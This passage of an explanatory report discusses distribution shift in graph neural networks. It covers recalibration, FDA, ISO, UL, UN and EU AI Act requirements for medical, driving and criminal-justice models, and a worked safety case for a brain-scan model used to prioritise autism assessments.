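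A certificate can't cover concept shift. It proves that a prediction stays the same, but if the meaning of the data changes, the correct prediction may change too.

Conformal prediction is easier to adapt. A new hospital can collect 99 labelled cases from its own patients and calculate a new threshold. The 90% guarantee then holds there even after a concept shift, as long as later patients are exchangeable with those 99. The hospital would have to repeat this whenever its scanner or patient population changed. Recalibration doesn't make the model more accurate. With two possible diagnoses, a model that performs no better than chance would have to give both for most patients to meet the guarantee.

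To guarantee coverage at a new hospital before it has any labelled cases, a developer would have to treat each hospital as a single data point. The developer could find a separate threshold that gives 90% coverage at each of nine hospitals not used in training, then use the highest. If the new hospital is exchangeable with those nine, that threshold has at least a 90% chance of giving at least 90% coverage there. The same method works for cities. It would require labelled data from nine extra sites, each with enough cases to estimate its threshold well, and the guarantee would fail for a site that differs in kind from the others.

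Courts can calibrate only on defendants whom judges released, because outcomes exist only for them, and adding more sites wouldn't change this. Detained defendants probably differ from released ones, so the guarantee wouldn't extend to them, although they are the people for whom a mistaken prediction of high risk matters most.

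## What do regulators and safety standards ask for?

Regulators generally ask developers to show that a model is accurate enough for its purpose and to monitor it in use, but they rarely specify how accurate it must be at a new hospital or in a new city. Several of the most relevant rules are not yet in force as of December 2026. US guidance on monitoring medical AI is still a draft, governments can block a UN regulation on driverless cars, and the EU's accuracy requirements for high-risk AI are at least a year away. None of these rules is specific to graph models.

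### Updating and monitoring medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change to a device normally requires another review. Retraining a machine learning model on scans from new hospitals changes the device, so it may require one too. A manufacturer can get such changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can then change an approved device without a new application if the change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

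The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance on the subject, recommends that a plan have three parts. For a GNN that reads brain scans, they might look like this:

- **Planned changes:** retraining the network once a year with scans from newly added hospitals.
- **Methods:** a leave-one-site-out test, with a minimum score that the retrained network must reach before release.
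- **Impact assessment:** a check on whether retraining helps new hospitals at the expense of old ones.

The guidance is not binding. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that it also explains which changes still require a new application. Using the network to diagnose a different disease would presumably require one.

These plans cover changes to the device, whereas distribution shift is a change in the data it receives. Replacing a hospital's scanner doesn't change the GNN, so the plan helps only if someone notices that accuracy has fallen and retrains the network.

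The FDA's position on monitoring is less settled. In January 2025, it announced draft guidance in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's warning that performance "may change or degrade over time" and its advice that manufacturers have a monitoring plan. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 but moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), so it aims to finish the guidance by autumn 2027.

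The FDA has also asked hospitals and companies how they monitor AI devices. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms, but the difference matters for monitoring. Tracking changes in input and output, as in the request's examples, would miss a pure concept shift. The request also asks how companies use clinical outcomes, which could reveal such a shift.

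Some companies would prefer to rely on existing controls. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes a submission that lists complaint handling and feedback monitoring as examples. These controls work well for a device that visibly breaks, but a doctor can't complain about a wrong prediction until someone discovers the error.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a newer discussion paper that also covers monitoring after approval, but only for devices that use generative AI. It wouldn't apply to a GNN that only classifies brain scans.

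### Hazards without a fault

A car can cause a collision even when every part works as designed. For example, Waymo said its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of the towed pickup in the two Phoenix collisions. ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2022, covers such hazards, which come from design limits or foreseeable misuse. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip.

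ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe, and search for unknown ones through simulation, track tests and driving. The experiment that tested LaneGCN on artificially bent roads was a search of this kind, since it revealed a previously unknown weakness.

Test driving by itself is a slow way to find rare hazards. Suppose a type of hazardous scene occurs at random, on average once per million kilometres. A test fleet then has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of encountering none in three million kilometres. Encountering none is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below one per million kilometres, but only for the roads, traffic and weather in the test. The developer would have to repeat the test in another city unless they can show that the two cities are alike in the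 ways that affect the rate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training and test data, the safety argument and monitoring in use. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US standards organisation UL, covers the safety case for an autonomous vehicle, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe. It lists what the argument should cover but sets no minimum accuracy. It also calls for developers to track measurements that show whether the argument still holds on the road. For a forecasting model, one such measurement could be how often another car ends up more than two metres from every predicted endpoint. The autonomous vehicle can check this within seconds, so a problem in a new city could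 show up on the first day.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. UN vehicle regulations, however, are binding in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads.

A much broader regulation on fully autonomous vehicles may follow. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, and that it relies on a safety case and a safety management system. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a shared method for validating automated driving systems, which should make it harder for a company to choose only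 the tests that suit its model.

After the forum's vote, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that belong to the underlying treaty six months from 30 July to object to the regulation. If no more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 as Regulation 185.

The US doesn't belong to that treaty but does belong to a parallel one, for which the forum has prepared a similar text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the text's requirements: virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitoring and reporting after deployment. Because the safety case covers the whole driving system, a forecasting model could perform badly in a new city without breaching the rules, as long as the rest of the system kept the car safe.

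### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk, including many diagnostic devices and tools that predict reoffending. Their developers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment.

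*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. For distribution shift, one problem is that Article 15 doesn't specify which data the stated accuracy should be measured on. The leaks in the autism screening system showed how much a poor choice of test can inflate that figure. Article 15 also doesn't define an "inconsistency" in the environment, so it is unclear whether a new scanner counts as one.

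Article 10, on data, addresses distribution shift more directly. It requires training and test data to take account of the geographical and other settings where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A developer who trained a GNN only on scans from large American universities would have trouble justifying its use in a small Spanish hospital, though the article doesn't require the developer to test it there.

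Most requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Risk tools for police, courts and prisons | From 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic devices that need outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
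| Cars | Not directly; vehicle laws are to adopt corresponding requirements |
| High-risk systems already on the market on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The rule in the last row deals poorly with distribution shift. A company could put a diagnostic GNN on the market in July 2028 and keep selling the same model to private clinics for years without meeting Article 15. Even if the clinics' scanners and patients changed completely, the new rules would apply only if the model's design changed. Other medical device law would still apply.

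The same regulation allows the European Commission to limit these requirements where product laws already give equivalent protection, so parts of Article 15 may never apply to medical devices. The regulation also replaces a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one, due by September 2027.

### Predicting who will commit a crime

The AI Act has banned some crime prediction since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers systems that use only profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A tool that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime is allowed, but counts as high-risk. A GNN that gave people a risk score just because they knew convicted offenders might well fall under the ban, but one that estimated convicted people's risk of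 reoffending probably wouldn't.

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives tools that predict reoffending for criminal courts, probation officers or prisons as an example of high-risk systems. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include tools that forecast where crime will happen without linking the forecast to identifiable people. The typical crime-forecasting GNN, with districts as nodes, would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

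This leaves a gap. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The earlier burglary example had a feedback loop of this kind, but the rule doesn't apply there because a district-level model isn't high-risk.

Even simple risk tools can become unreliable without regular checks. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool based on statistical regression rather than a graph, about 44,000 times a year. An investigation described by the Future of Privacy Forum found that OxRec had misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

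US federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN, which adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history and behaviour in prison. The score helps determine whether prisoners can use earned credits to leave prison earlier. PATTERN isn't a GNN either, but the First Step Act of 2018 requires the Attorney General to review and validate the assessment system every year. To validate it, researchers compare PATTERN's predictions with what happened to people after release. The National Institute of Justice's 2021 review found that PATTERN predicted reoffending fairly well overall but over- or underestimated the risk for some racial groups.

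Validating PATTERN on people released after those in its original sample is a much better test than a random split of old data, but it is slow. PATTERN predicts outcomes within three years of release, so a validation in 2026 can use full outcomes only for people released by 2023. Because the outcomes include new arrests, validation also can't separate a change in people's behaviour from a change in policing.

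### Who checks, and when

| Setting | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | FDA reviews the application, for devices that need one | Manufacturer monitors; FDA can act on reported problems |
| Medical devices, EU | Independent assessment body, for all but the lowest-risk devices | Manufacturer monitors; national authorities can investigate |
| Driverless cars, new UN regulation | National approval authority | Manufacturer monitors and reports |
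| Driverless cars, US | Manufacturer certifies that it meets federal standards | Manufacturer reports defects; the federal regulator can order a recall |
| Reoffending tools, EU | Developer assesses its own system | Developer monitors; national authorities can investigate |
| PATTERN, US federal prisons | Justice Department | Justice Department validates it every year |

Of the three fields, criminal justice is the one where the EU requires the least outside checking before a tool is used, and also the one where it is hardest to learn from experience. A company that sells a risk tool to courts can certify its own compliance, whereas most diagnostic software needs approval from an independent body. The clearest requirement for repeated testing applies to PATTERN, the risk tool used in US federal prisons, but the law that sets it covers only the federal system.

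It isn't obvious which experts should assess a GNN. The July regulation lists technology codes that EU assessment bodies use to describe their expertise. It has codes for structured data, for signals and audio, for text, and for images and video, but none for graphs. A GNN that turns an MRI scan into a table of correlations could fall under three of them. An image specialist might examine the scans carefully but overlook the rule that decides which brain regions are linked.

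That rule is one of many choices left to the developer, along with the number of test hospitals, the minimum accuracy at each and the size of drop that should stop the model's use. A safety case can make these choices explicit so that others can challenge them.

### A safety case for a brain-scan model

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. Each of its six stages produces evidence and an argument that the evidence is good enough. The table applies the stages to an imaginary GNN that helps a hospital decide which children on an autism waiting list to assess first.

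| AMLAS stage | What it could contain here |
|---|---|
| Scope | The GNN only changes the order of the list. A specialist still assesses every child, so the main harm from an error is delay. |
| Safety requirements | It flags at least 80% of children with autism and at most 30% of the others. |
| Data | Scans come from many hospitals, with diagnoses made by the same criteria. |
| Training | The team chooses settings without using the test hospitals, and compares the GNN with a model that ignores the graph. |
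| Verification | The GNN meets both requirements on new cases that the training team has never seen. |
| Deployment | The hospital checks every scan against the operating limits and monitors results. |

The claim is that the GNN meets both safety requirements at this hospital, within the stated limits. It is deliberately narrow and doesn't extend to other hospitals.

The case would set operating limits for the children's ages, the scanner and its software, the minimum scan length and the maximum head movement. It would also fix how the hospital builds the graph, including the number of links per region and the brain atlas, which made a large difference in the CORE experiments. If a scan falls outside the limits, the GNN makes no prediction and the child keeps their place on the list.

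Results from other hospitals can justify a trial, but the claim is about this hospital. It could run the GNN without acting on its predictions until specialists have diagnosed autism in 100 children and ruled it out in 100 others. The hospital could conclude with 95% confidence that the GNN flags at least 80% of children with autism if it flagged at least 87 of the first 100. It could conclude with the same confidence that the GNN flags at most 30% of children without autism if it flagged no more than 22 of the other 100. The trial would need 200 children, more than any single site contributed to ABIDE.

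Current models would almost certainly fail to meet both requirements. In the strict test by Ubaida and colleagues, the graph attention network flagged nearly twice the permitted share of people without autism. Changing its threshold wouldn't be enough, because meeting both requirements takes an AUC of about 0.83 if scores in both groups follow normal curves of the same width, and the network's AUC was 0.648. Conformal prediction wouldn't help, since it leaves the model's accuracy unchanged.

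Because specialists assess every child, the hospital can monitor the GNN by comparing each prediction with the eventual diagnosis. The specialists shouldn't see the GNN's result first, since it might influence their diagnosis. The hospital also has to group children by scan date and wait until everyone in a group has a diagnosis before counting how many cases the GNN missed. Otherwise, the first diagnoses would come mostly from flagged children, whom the hospital sees first, and the GNN would appear to miss hardly anyone.

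The hospital could stop using the GNN if it misses 16 or more children in any group of 50 with autism. If the GNN still flags 80% of such children, it has only a 3% chance of reaching this limit in a given group. The chance rises to 43% if it flags 70% and to 90% if it flags 60%, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed for some time. A hospital that diagnoses five children with autism a month would also need ten months to fill one group. The case therefore also needs a faster condition, under which the hospital stops using the GNN if the scanner, its software or the method of building the graph changes, until the GNN passes a new trial.

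A safety case can still give false assurance if its writers begin by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A developer could make the same mistake with a GNN that has worked well at ten hospitals. Someone independent of the developer should look for flaws in the safety case before the hospital relies on it, such as a type of scan that is within the limits but makes the model fail.
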